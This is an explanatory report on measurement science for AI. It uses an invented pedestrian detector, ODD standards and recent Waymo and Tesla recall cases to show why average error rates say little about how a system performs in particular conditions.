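# Metrology for AI: measuring operating conditions and robustness beyond error rates

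## What metrology is and what it would measure in an AI system

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, whose dictionary the field shares, defines metrology as "the science of measurement and its application" (JCGM, 2012). It covers units, instruments, checking instruments against references, and stating how far off a result can be. In *Fundamental concepts of metrology*, Mari (2025) argues that a "public and transparent statement of reliability", rather than truth or quality, separates a measurement result from an opinion.

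Developers of AI systems publish numbers, most often an average error rate on a set of test examples. Metrology for AI attempts to define what those numbers refer to and to state their uncertainty and the conditions in which they hold, as metrology already does for the readings of a good scale.

### A pedestrian detector and its usual test

A pedestrian detector in an automated car, for example, receives a stream of images from a camera. It uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than hand-written rules. The network draws a rectangle around each pedestrian it finds and gives each rectangle a confidence score between 0 and 1. The car's software discards rectangles below a chosen score and uses the rest to decide whether to brake.

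To test such a detector, engineers collect images that played no part in the training, and human annotators draw a rectangle around every pedestrian in them. The engineers then run the detector on the same images, and a scoring program pairs its rectangles with the human ones. A common rule accepts a pair if the overlap is at least half of the area that the two rectangles cover together. A human rectangle without a partner is a miss, and a detector rectangle without a partner is a false alarm. If the annotators marked 10,000 pedestrians and the detector missed 500, its miss rate is 5%. (These figures, like the other figures for the detector below, are invented for illustration.)

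### Using AI to measure, and measuring AI

The term "AI metrology" covers two activities. One puts machine learning inside a device that measures something else, such as temperature. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson et al., 2024) describes an example from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national metrology institute. A thermocouple, which infers temperature from a voltage, degrades in high heat, and its readings drift by an unknown amount. NPL built one with a small metal ingot inside. While the ingot melts, the indicated temperature stays level, and the difference between this plateau and the metal's known melting point shows how far the device has drifted. People used to find the plateau by eye, but a machine-learning model now finds it and gives an uncertainty.

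The other activity is measuring the AI system itself. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* supports this, arguing that metrological practice offers a transparent and well-defined way to test AI systems, their data and their algorithms. It also concedes that the thoroughness of metrology is hard to reconcile with the pace of AI development.

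The boundary between measuring with an AI system and measuring the system itself is not perfectly sharp. Levene's *Uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence and machine learning* treats the output of any deployed AI system, such as a weather forecast, as the result of a complex measurement on its inputs. On that view, the pedestrian detector is a measuring device when it is in use. But the rest of this report is about measuring AI systems themselves, for example how often the detector misses people and in what conditions.

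### The vocabulary and its current edition

JCGM, a joint body of eight international organisations, publishes its dictionary as the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, or VIM. The third edition came out in 2008 and was reissued with minor corrections in 2012. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that the committee agreed in January 2026 to put the final draft of the fourth edition to a six-month vote of its members. Two of those members, ISO and IEC, circulated the draft as *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), with voting from 21 April to 14 July and a warning not to refer to it as a standard before publication. The 2012 text therefore remains the one to cite until the fourth edition appears.

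The draft adds a chapter on classifying *nominal properties*, which have no size, such as blood group or being a pedestrian. This change matters for AI because, in the third edition, measurement does not apply to such properties, so a detector that labels a shape as a pedestrian is, strictly, not measuring anything. The draft calls these classifications examinations and has entries for examination uncertainty and examination traceability. The miss rate can be measured under either edition, because it is a ratio of two counts and JCGM treats numbers of entities as quantities.

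"Accuracy" and "error" have different meanings in machine learning and in the VIM. Accuracy in machine learning is usually the percentage of correct answers, while in the VIM it means closeness to a true value and is not expressed as a number. A detector's "error rate" is its rate of mistakes, but an error in the VIM is a measured value minus a reference value, and JCGM warns against confusing it with a mistake.

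### Measurand and influence quantity

The *measurand* is the quantity that someone intends to measure, and its definition includes the relevant conditions. If the measurand is the air temperature in the shade, a thermometer on a sunny wall measures the wrong quantity. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is the measurand. In a room at 23 °C the rod has a different length, and the person measuring it must correct for the difference.

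By this standard, "the miss rate of the detector" is an incomplete definition. It does not specify how far away the pedestrians are, which could be 10 metres or 80, or whether it is day or night. It also does not specify whether to count a person pushing a bicycle or someone whose legs are all that is visible behind a van. JCGM calls the uncertainty left by such gaps *definitional uncertainty* and treats it as the lowest uncertainty that any test of the measurand can reach, however large the test.

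An *influence quantity* is a quantity other than the measurand that changes the result. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML)'s *influence quantity* (2022) lists temperature and humidity for a load cell, the sensor inside a weighing machine. Fog, darkness, rain and dirt on the lens are obvious candidates for the detector.

The third edition of the VIM defines *influence quantity* more strictly, as one that changes the relation between the reading and the result without changing the quantity being measured. When a machinist measures a rod with a micrometer, the micrometer's temperature qualifies, whereas the rod's temperature can be part of the definition of the measurand. If a test engineer compresses the stored images, the test result changes but the detector on the road behaves as before, so compression is an influence quantity even in the strict sense. Fog changes how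 often the detector misses people, so it counts only in the older, wider sense, which OIML keeps and JCGM's own guide to uncertainty also uses. This report uses the wider sense because it is more practical for AI, though the strict sense is a useful reminder that a test score can change because of the test itself.

### Uncertainty, calibration and traceability

*Measurement uncertainty* is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. If a kitchen scale shows 500 g with an uncertainty of 2 g, the flour on it could reasonably weigh 498 g or 502 g. JCGM distinguishes Type A evaluation of uncertainty, which uses the statistics of repeated measurements, from Type B, which uses anything else, such as a calibration certificate or experience.

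Both apply to the detector. With 500 misses among n = 10,000 pedestrians, the miss rate is p = 0.05, and if the pedestrians are independent of one another, its Type A standard uncertainty is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.22 percentage points. Suppose a recheck of some of the labels suggests that annotators' mistakes add a Type B uncertainty of 0.5 points. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the two squares, or 0.55 points. Metrologists often double this number to get a wider interval, which gives 5.0% ± 1.1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the labels, so collecting more images would hardly reduce it. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since twenty frames of one person at one crossing are nearly one observation.

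The definition of uncertainty has been in dispute. A proposal for the fourth edition would have defined it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". According to JCGM, two thirds of about 450 respondents at an online seminar in July 2025 favoured the proposal, but half also wanted more justification. The draft keeps the mathematical definition.

*Calibration* establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known reference values, including the uncertainties in both, and then uses that relation to convert later readings into measurement results. A thermometer that shows 0.4 °C in melting ice reads 0.4 degrees too high at that point. To calibrate the detector, an engineer could place dummies at surveyed distances in measured light and record its scores. Machine-learning researchers use the word more narrowly. They call a model's confidence scores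 "calibrated" if, for example, nine in ten rectangles scored 0.9 contain a pedestrian. JCGM also warns against confusing calibration with adjustment. Retraining the network is an adjustment, and it makes the old calibration out of date.

JCGM defines *metrological traceability* as a property of a measurement result, not of an instrument. A documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links the result to a reference, and each calibration adds to the uncertainty. A reading from a shop's scale can be traced to test weights, then to a laboratory's more accurate weights, and ultimately to the kilogram. The detector's miss rate can be traced to the rectangles the annotators drew, but the chain usually stops there. The annotators follow a labelling instruction, which another company may have written differently. A visibility meter beside the test track can have a calibration certificate, so the fog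 density may be traceable even where the miss rate is not.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and resolution

*Repeatability* is the agreement between measurements that the same people make with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place, within a short time. Someone who steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute is checking its repeatability. *Reproducibility* is the agreement between measurements that different people make in different places with different equipment. Someone who compares their weight at home with their weight on the doctor's scale is checking reproducibility.

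A detector running on stored images can look perfectly repeatable, because the same software on the same files gives the same, or nearly the same, rectangles. This doesn't show that the detector is accurate, since a scale that always reads two kilograms too high is also repeatable. Repeatability is harder to achieve on a test track, where the sun moves and the wind turns the dummy. Reproducibility is stricter still, because a second laboratory, with another camera of the same model and its own images and annotators, should get a compatible miss rate. JCGM expects a specification to list, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

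*Resolution* is the smallest difference that an instrument can detect. A bathroom scale that displays steps of 100 g cannot reliably show the effect of a sip of water. For the detector, the instrument is the test, not the camera. With 10,000 pedestrians, one additional miss changes the miss rate by 0.01 percentage points, far below the uncertainty. But if only 200 of them appear at night in rain, one miss changes the rate for that condition by half a point, and at a miss rate of 5% the standard uncertainty is about 1.5 points. A fresh test of that size could not reliably detect an update that cut misses in night rain from 5% to 4%.

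### Rated operating conditions

A physical instrument's data sheet limits its accuracy claims to *rated operating conditions*, which JCGM defines as those that must hold during measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. They generally consist of intervals for the quantity being measured and for the influence quantities. For weighing instruments, OIML's *rated operating conditions* (2022) specifies that the instrument's characteristics should stay inside the maximum permissible errors within these ranges.

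The VIM defines two related terms. A *reference operating condition* is the setting that a standard prescribes for evaluating instruments or comparing results. A *limiting operating condition* is the extreme that an instrument must withstand and still work properly once it returns to its rated range. The sheet below treats the detector as the instrument.

| Entry on the sheet | Laboratory scale | Pedestrian detector |
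|---|---|---|
| Range of what it measures or detects | 1 g to 5 kg | Pedestrians over 1 m tall, 5 to 60 m away, at least half visible |
| Rated influence quantities | 10 to 30 °C; humidity below 80% | Illuminance above 10 lux; visibility above 200 m; rain below 10 mm per hour; lens clean |
| Permissible error in that range | 0.1 g | At most 2% of pedestrians missed; at most one false alarm per 100 km |
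| Reference conditions | 20 °C, level table, no draught | Overcast noon, dry road, standing adult dummy at 20 m |
| Limiting conditions | Storage at −20 °C | Low sun straight into the lens; mud on the lens, then cleaned |

A full sheet would also state the uncertainty of each performance figure and the exact versions of the camera and software, because changing either one makes it a different instrument.

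A detector in a car presents two difficulties that have no real counterpart with the scale. The first is knowing whether the operating conditions are met. Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, points out that nobody can assign a result without knowing whether the relevant influence quantities lie within the specified range. A laboratory assistant can check a wall thermometer, but the car has to estimate how thick the fog is, perhaps with the same camera that the fog impairs. The second difficulty is knowing which quantities to list. The maker of a scale knows from physics that temperature matters and that the colour of the sample does not. No comparable theory exists for a neural network, and Adel and colleagues note that changes to an image too small for a person to see can alter the predicted class. A detector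 may therefore fail because of something nobody thought to list, even when every quantity on its sheet is within its interval.

### Operational design domain, robustness and distribution shift

Engineers of automated vehicles use a counterpart to the rated range called the *operational design domain* (ODD). This is the set of conditions under which the designers intend the system to function, such as city streets below 50 km/h, in daylight, without snow. Formal schemes exist for describing an ODD. An ODD resembles the second row of the table without the third, because it specifies the conditions in which the car may drive itself but does not by itself quantify how well the detector works in them.

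*Robustness* is how well performance holds as conditions change over a stated range. The VIM defines a simple component of this, *variation due to an influence quantity*, as the difference in reading when that quantity takes two values in turn while the measured value stays the same. A scale that shows 500.0 g at 20 °C and 500.6 g at 35 °C has a variation of 0.6 g. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clear air and 12% in a given fog, the analogous figure is 7 percentage points. A claim of robustness needs to state the range, because a detector can be robust to rain but fail in low sun.

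*Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the test data and the field data. It occurs, for example, when engineers test a detector in a dry, bright city and a company then deploys it in a wet, dark one. It can also occur entirely inside the ODD. Night may be permitted in both testing and deployment but account for a tenth of the test images and four tenths of the driving. Distribution shift differs from instrumental drift, which NPL India defines as a change over time in the readings that comes from changes in the instrument. Under distribution shift, the detector's miss rate can rise because the streets are different, even if none of its parameters have changed.

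## Why an average error rate does not describe a system

An average error rate is a weighted sum. Let p(c) be the share of test frames (single camera images) that engineers recorded in condition c, such as rain. Let e(c) be the share of those frames on which the detector makes a mistake. The average is then

E = Σ p(c) × e(c),

where the sum runs over all the conditions in the test and the shares p(c) add up to 1. The error rates e(c) are a property of the detector. The shares p(c) are a property of the place and the season in which someone drove the camera around.

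### Two detectors with nearly the same score

The table compares two invented detectors in two invented places.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Average, dry city | Average, foggy coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames, dry city | 90% | 9% | 1% | | |
| Share of frames, foggy coast | 70% | 15% | 15% | | |
| Errors of detector A | 1% | 4% | 10% | 1.36% | 2.8% |
| Errors of detector B | 0.8% | 3% | 40% | 1.39% | 7.0% |

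In the dry city, A's average error rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 4% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.36%. B's is 1.39%, so a buyer would reasonably treat the two as equal. On the foggy coast, distribution shift alone doubles A's average to 2.8% and raises B's fivefold to 7.0%. Fog accounts for 0.4 percentage points of B's average in the city and 6 points on the coast, where it causes six in every seven of B's errors.

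The ranking of detectors also depends on where they are tested. B is slightly better than A in clear weather and rain, so it has the lower average wherever fog is rare enough. If clear frames still outnumber rainy ones by ten to one, the two averages are equal when fog makes up about 0.9% of the frames. A detector can even be better in every condition and still have a worse average, if it is tested in harder conditions. Suppose detector C errs on 0.8% of clear, 3% of rainy and 8% of foggy frames, and its maker tests it on the coast. Its average error rate there is 2.2%, compared with A's 1.36% in the city, although C has a lower error rate than A in all three kinds of weather. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

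Claims of improvement have the same weakness. Replacing B with A cuts errors by a factor of 2.5 on the coast and by almost nothing in the city. In November 2026 Tesla released version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system. Tesla claims in the release notes, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), that a new vision component improves the "critical intervention rate by 25x". A driver would need the intervention rates in fog before and after the update to know whether that factor holds there.

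If makers published e(c), buyers could use their own p(c) to calculate the average error rate for the place where they intend to use the system. In automated driving, a vehicle's *target operational domain* is the set of conditions it will meet in a particular deployment, together with their frequencies.

How well we can separate the effect of the detector from the effect of the place depends on how we define the conditions. "Fog" includes both a light haze and fog that hides the end of the bonnet. Suppose B errs on 20% of frames in thin fog and 80% in thick fog. If a third of the fog is thick, its error rate in fog is 40%, but in a valley where half the fog is thick, it is 50%. So e(fog) also depends on a hidden p, the proportions of thin and thick fog in that place. Using narrower conditions, defined by measured visibility rather than words, reduces this problem but leaves fewer frames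 in each condition.

### What else is missing from the average

The sum counts every error equally, whatever its consequences. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² (firm braking on a dry road) stops in about 21 metres. If its detector misses a pedestrian at 60 metres but finds them a few frames later, the car still has room to stop, but not if it first detects them at 15 metres. To account for this, an engineer could multiply each term by h(c), the expected harm of an error in condition c, giving Σ p(c) × e(c) × h(c). Rain is likely to raise e by obscuring the camera and h by lengthening the braking distance.

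An average error rate also omits when the errors occur. At 30 frames per second, a detector with a 1% miss rate might miss each pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, and tracking software can fill such short gaps. A detector with the same miss rate might instead find 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every frame and never detect the remaining one, who would be in serious danger.

Errors can cluster across a whole fleet too, because the cars run the same software and meet the same event together. During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Clusters can also follow software releases. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an earlier Waymo recall, which covers software released on or after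 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. On 22 September, a driverless car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. A yearly average would hide any difference between those eleven weeks and the rest of the year.

A detector can lose range without its accuracy score falling. For example, a detector might first pick up pedestrians at 60 metres in clear air and at 20 metres in fog. If the scoring program counts a pedestrian as found once any frame contains a match, the detector gets a perfect score in both conditions, even though 20 metres is less than the stopping distance above. A frame-by-frame score would count the lost range as additional misses, but would not separate them from misses with other causes.

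Finally, a condition that is absent from the test has p(c) = 0, so its error rate drops out of the sum however high it is. If the engineers in the dry city had not tested on foggy days, A would have scored 1.27% and B 1.00%, and B would have looked clearly better. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. If the test images come from the same collection, the test has the same gap and cannot reveal it. The National Academies also warn of slower changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor, and note that AI models cannot reliably recognise inputs unlike their training data.

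### Failures in particular conditions

Waymo's average safety record was good when it recalled 3,791 robotaxis in spring 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026) cites the company's own data from 170 million miles without a human driver, according to which its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. The recall concerned a defect specific to flooding on higher-speed roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross, according to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 4 April, an empty robotaxi needed rescue from high water in San Antonio. On 20 April, another empty one drove onto a flooded road in the city and the water swept it into a creek, where crews recovered it four days later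 (WPXI, *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads*, 2026).

The relevant condition was deep water on a fast road. A test set could include many examples of deep water and many of fast roads, but few of both together. The failure also came after the car had detected the water and slowed, so a test of flood detection alone would have recorded a success.

NHTSA (2026) confirmed in a letter to Waymo that the full remedy was still under development. IBTimes UK reports that in the meantime Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. These changes reduce p(c) for flooded fast roads but leave e(c) the same. They are sensible precautions, and they would improve the average even if the software got no better at handling floods. The recall does not contradict Waymo's pedestrian figure, which did not measure how the cars handle floods.

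Tesla's FSD, which relies on cameras alone and requires driver supervision, is a less settled case. Since 2021, the cars have also had a "degradation detection" system, meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver. In March 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, closed its preliminary evaluation and upgraded the investigation (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. In some cases found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

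Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that NHTSA was examining six more crashes for a possible link. The agency must upgrade a probe before it can seek a recall, so the upgrade is not a finding of a defect. Nine crashes would barely change the average crash rate of a fleet that size, but calculating the crash rate in glare requires knowing how many miles the cars drove in glare. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

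The regulator next asked for measurements by condition. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from July, asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which FSD can detect an object and the maximum at which it can classify one. It requests both in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, with the fog density or visibility range where Tesla knows it. If Tesla has no such figures or comparable test data, it must explain in detail how it expects performance to differ from the ideal case. These are requests for e(c) in physical units. The letter also asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, which would give a denominator for the overall crash rate but not for the rate in fog.

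### The case for a measurement science

Complaints about poorly defined results extend beyond cars. Keller, Steed and Bergman make one in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that evaluates leading AI models. They argue that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid. For example, a developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test measured its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, which is a different measurand.

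Keller and colleagues also criticise evaluators who generalise their results beyond the test setting without justification or who publish benchmark results without error bars. One of their open questions is how to distinguish worst-case performance from average-case reliability, which is the problem with detector B. They do not count how many evaluations have these faults, so their "many" is an expert judgement.

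Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, set out research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. In their section on metrology, they find that current approaches to risk assessment for general-purpose AI generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They also find that benchmarks and audits often have weak *external validity*, which means their results do not carry over well to real use. The dry-city score, for example, has weak external validity when applied to the coast.

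Song and colleagues also argue that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. Suppose a regulator allows a detector to miss at most 5% of pedestrians, and the test has an uncertainty of ±1.1 percentage points. A cautious maker then has to measure 3.9% or less before claiming to comply. With an uncertainty of ±0.3 points, 4.7% would be enough. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to want better measurements. Their paper is a research agenda, however, and contains no example of an AI failure that better metrology prevented.

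NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* records that panellists at a 2021 workshop urged developers to measure what matters rather than what is easy to measure. Jane Pinelis, of the US Department of Defense, described a robust test process as one that verifies that a system works across the full set of conditions. Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, said his company had found it better to have many somewhat reliable tests than a few very reliable ones. The example of the two detectors supports his view. In a dry-city test of 10,000 frames, only 100 are foggy. If those frames are independent, they place B's error rate in fog between roughly 30% and 50%, and A's between 4% and 16%. These rough estimates would help a buyer more than a more precise average error rate.

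### Do better scores mean better systems?

A serious objection is that developers could measure all of this, improve every number and still not have a more reliable system. The evidence comes from a Stanford project that CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, funded and published in summary. The researchers evaluated more than 500 image-recognition models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. They scored each model on five measures:

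- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on somewhat different data, such as images from another hospital's scanner
- ability to flag data unlike anything in training
- calibration of confidence scores, in the machine-learning sense
- resistance to images that someone has altered to fool it

They then changed the training data, the model design or the training procedure and checked which scores changed. Almost every change improved only one score. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected robustness on somewhat different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the flagging of unfamiliar inputs. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that the five measures are largely independent, with a few exceptions that seem specific to one dataset. This fits the hypothesis that modern networks have so many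 adjustable parameters that designing for one measure leaves the others unconstrained. CSET infers that improving measured properties may leave unmeasured ones, including real-world performance, unchanged.

This gets worse if a team's target is the average error rate. In the dry city, halving detector A's errors in clear weather cuts its average by 0.45 percentage points, while halving its errors in fog cuts it by 0.05. The team therefore has nine times as much to gain from halving the errors in clear weather, where the detector already works well.

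These results count against relying on any single score, including the average error rate. If the measures are independent, evaluators have to take each one separately. CSET concludes that a single technical specification for reliability would be a mistake, and that regulators should decide which aspects matter for each use. It also suggests that, with a complete set of measures, developers could improve them one at a time without worsening the others.

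Some changes also improved several measures at once. The most promising was fine-tuning a model already trained on a loosely related task, instead of training one from scratch. According to CSET, this raised a combined score for the five measures by over 10%, mainly through better robustness, but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. A buyer who looked only at average error on familiar data would therefore have preferred the less robust model.

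Resistance to altered images is at best a proxy for how well a detector works in fog, and the study gives good reason to doubt such proxies. The miss rate in fog of a stated density, at stated distances, directly measures what matters to a driver. If that rate falls on fresh test data, the detector has become more reliable in that fog.

The reply therefore works only for conditions that someone has listed and can reproduce in a test, because CSET's hopeful suggestion depends on a complete set of measures and nobody knows how to show that a set is complete. We cannot estimate the remaining gap from the study, which covered image classifiers on three datasets and did not follow any of them into use. Developers also have to look for missing conditions after deployment. Field monitoring revealed the school-bus incident of September 2025, according to NHTSA's recall report.

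## Specifying the operating environment

Measuring an error rate for each condition requires a list of clearly defined conditions. "Bad weather" is too vague to include, because people can disagree about whether a given morning qualifies. Engineers therefore describe the environment with parameters, such as visibility in metres, and give each parameter a range. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of all combinations of parameter values within those ranges, minus any exceptions the developer states.

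### ISO 34503 and its British forerunner

ISO (2023) published ISO 34503 as the international standard for writing such a description. It applies mainly to vehicles at automation level 3, where a driver must take over on request, and level 4, where the vehicle needs no driver to fall back on. It sorts the environment into three branches:

- scenery, meaning fixed things such as road types, lanes, junctions and road surfaces (traffic lights count as scenery, although they change)
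- environmental conditions, meaning temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and the vehicle's data connections
- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the automated vehicle itself

The branches come from PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which Khastgir (2020) wrote for the British Standards Institution (BSI). The 2020 version made air temperature optional and left the format of the description open, whereas ISO 34503 has a heading for temperature and rules for the format. According to BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), PAS 1883 informed ISO 34503 and has since become a guide to using it.

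To prevent vague claims, Khastgir requires a developer who permits a broad category to comply with everything in it, including what the description does not mention. A company that permits roundabouts without specifying which kinds has therefore claimed that its car can also handle mini-roundabouts and double roundabouts.

Ranges can also depend on one another. For example, a car's maximum speed might be 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. Khastgir points out that a checklist with one row per attribute may not capture such a dependency, while a written rule can.

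### Three kinds of domain

ISO 34503 defines the ODD, the target operational domain (TOD) of a particular deployment, and the *current operational domain* (COD), which is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. It defines the TOD as a set of conditions and does not mention how often each occurs. *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, 2024) treats the TOD as a statistical distribution, and the table below does the same.

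The table gives an invented specification for the pedestrian detector, with the foggy coast as its TOD. The first two rows are scenery, the next four are environmental conditions and the last two are dynamic elements.

| Parameter | How to state it | ODD | Share of driving time outside the ODD on the coast | COD on one November morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | km/h, from a map | Up to 50 | 0% | 50 |
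| Road surface | Category | Dry, damp, wet or leaf-covered; no ice, snow or standing water | 1% | Wet |
| Rain | mm/h, one-minute mean at a roadside gauge | Below 10 | 1% | 0 |
| Visibility | Meteorological optical range in metres, one-minute mean | Above 200 | 4% | 240 |
| Illuminance | Lux on a level surface beside the road | Above 10 | 12% | 900 |
| Sun position | Height above the horizon, and direction from the car | Not below 5° when ahead of the car | 2% | 6°, behind the car |
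| Pedestrians nearby | Number within 60 m | Up to 30 | 0% | 4 |
| Car's own speed | km/h | Up to 50 | 0% | 35 |

*Meteorological optical range* (MOR) is the distance over which the air reduces a light beam to 5% of its initial strength. This table omits the clean lens listed on the detector's data sheet because it is a condition of the car rather than of its environment. ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle in an annex.

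On this November morning, every parameter is within its range, so the car is allowed to drive itself. But visibility is only 40 m above its limit, so the uncertainty of the visibility reading could affect that decision.

The fourth column adds up to 20%. If the excluded conditions never coincide, the car is outside its ODD for 20% of the driving time. But if all the dense fog, heavy rain and bad road surfaces occur in the dark, the figure is 14%, because darkness already excludes those hours. To work out how often its service will stop, a company therefore needs to know how often the conditions occur together, as well as how often each occurs.

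When the TOD extends beyond the ODD, as it does here, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk. For example, the car might perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as stopping at the roadside. ISO also acknowledges that no practical ODD description will cover everything that occurs in a TOD.

### Every parameter must be measurable on the road

A visibility limit of 200 m is no use to a car that cannot estimate visibility. Khastgir requires the automated system to monitor its ODD attributes while it drives, although a safety operator may do this during trials. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory say it is imperative that every parameter be measurable when and where the vehicle operates. They add in a footnote that requiring an estimate "by some traceable means" would be more accurate. On this interpretation, a cheap rain sensor is acceptable if someone has compared it with a calibrated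 gauge and recorded how much their readings can differ.

Some conditions in the table are easier for the car to measure than others. A map supplies the speed limit, a light sensor measures illuminance, and the car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location. Visibility is harder to measure and may require a reading from a roadside instrument. Counting pedestrians is more of a problem if the car uses the detector under test. When the detector misses people in a crowd, the count falls, and the car appears to be within its limit of 30 pedestrians. Using a separate sensor for the count would avoid this.

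A parameter can be well defined but impractical to monitor, as with snowfall. Khastgir classifies snowfall by visibility as a human observer judges it, because snowfall rates are hard to measure directly. Moderate snow corresponds to visibility of between 0.5 km and 1 km, but a driverless car has no human observer to judge this. The British specification and ISO 34503 both exclude monitoring requirements from their scope.

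Measurability also depends on the sensor. MOR describes the attenuation of visible light, so it suits a camera. Radar uses much longer wavelengths, so fog that obscures a camera's view may hardly affect it. A specification for a car with both sensors may need more than one parameter for the same fog.

### Why "10 mm/h of rain" is incomplete

Suppose a shower drops 1 mm of rain in two minutes and the rest of the hour is dry. A gauge that averages over one minute reads 30 mm/h during the shower, while the hourly average is 1 mm/h. Under Khastgir's suggested bands, the first is heavy rain (7.6 to 50 mm/h) and the second is light rain (below 2.5 mm/h). The shower therefore exceeds the detector's limit of 10 mm/h by the one-minute average but not by the hourly average.

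The area matters in the same way. If the shower covers 1 km² of a 5 km by 5 km weather-radar cell and the other 24 km² are dry, the average over the cell is 30/25 = 1.2 mm/h. A car in the shower would receive a reading of light rain.

Khastgir therefore requires a specification to state both the time and the area over which rainfall is averaged. One of his examples is a rain gauge's one-minute average, which matches the interval in *EN 17277:2019* (2019), a European standard for rain gauges. For wind, he asks for a mean speed over a stated interval, preferably 2 to 10 minutes, and a gust speed based on three-second averages.

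PAS 1883 does not follow this rule in its own case study, a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The trial's ODD permits rain "up to 10 mm/h" and wind up to 15 m/s without giving an averaging time for either. It also permits standing water in "small depths only", which leaves the operator to decide what is small. The later guide may help, since BSI's outline for public consultation, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time. Even a fully specified rain rate predicts a sensor's losses poorly, because the losses also depend on drop size.

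### NIST's Operating Envelope Specification

NIST has proposed a different description, the *Operating Envelope Specification* (OES), which describes the driving environment in a structured form that software can use in calculations (Griffor, Wollman and Greer, 2021, *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1*). *Representing Knowledge about Cyber-Physical Systems and IoT* (Griffor, 2021) explains that a manufacturer chooses its own ODD and competes on it, whereas the OES is non-competitive and measures all the operating conditions. Electronics Online's *Cruising toward self-driving cars* compares the ODD to a car's résumé and the OES to a job description with its associated metrics.

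Griffor divides the OES into three sets of data. The reference set lists which conditions to describe, such as lane width. The nominal set contains the normal values for a particular road, and the actual set contains current changes to those values. For the detector's car, the nominal set might give a lane width of 3.2 m on a harbour road. The actual set might record a width of 2.6 m until Friday because of roadworks.

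ISO 34503 helps a developer write down limits, while the OES would help a city or a test laboratory supply the values to compare with those limits. NIST expects the car to need these values too as it drives. The nominal and actual sets together would contain much of what ISO calls the COD.

The difficulty with an OES is the quantity of data. In 2021 Griffor called the information vast and listed ways to deliver it to vehicles, and statistics on weather and traffic, as future work. NIST has since used the OES, alongside ODDs and specifications of behaviour, in a broader framework for describing and testing automated driving features. Someone still has to collect the data, for example by surveying nominal lane widths, before a car can use it.

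### Covering the combinations

ISO requires developers to check how much of the operational design domain (ODD) their test scenarios cover. It also considers testing outside the ODD important, in case someone uses the car where its designers did not intend.

Suppose the engineers divide each of the eight parameters in the table into four levels. Visibility, for example, might have the levels 200 to 300 m, 300 m to 1 km, 1 to 5 km, and above 5 km. This gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Testing them all at ten minutes each would take about 455 days without a break.

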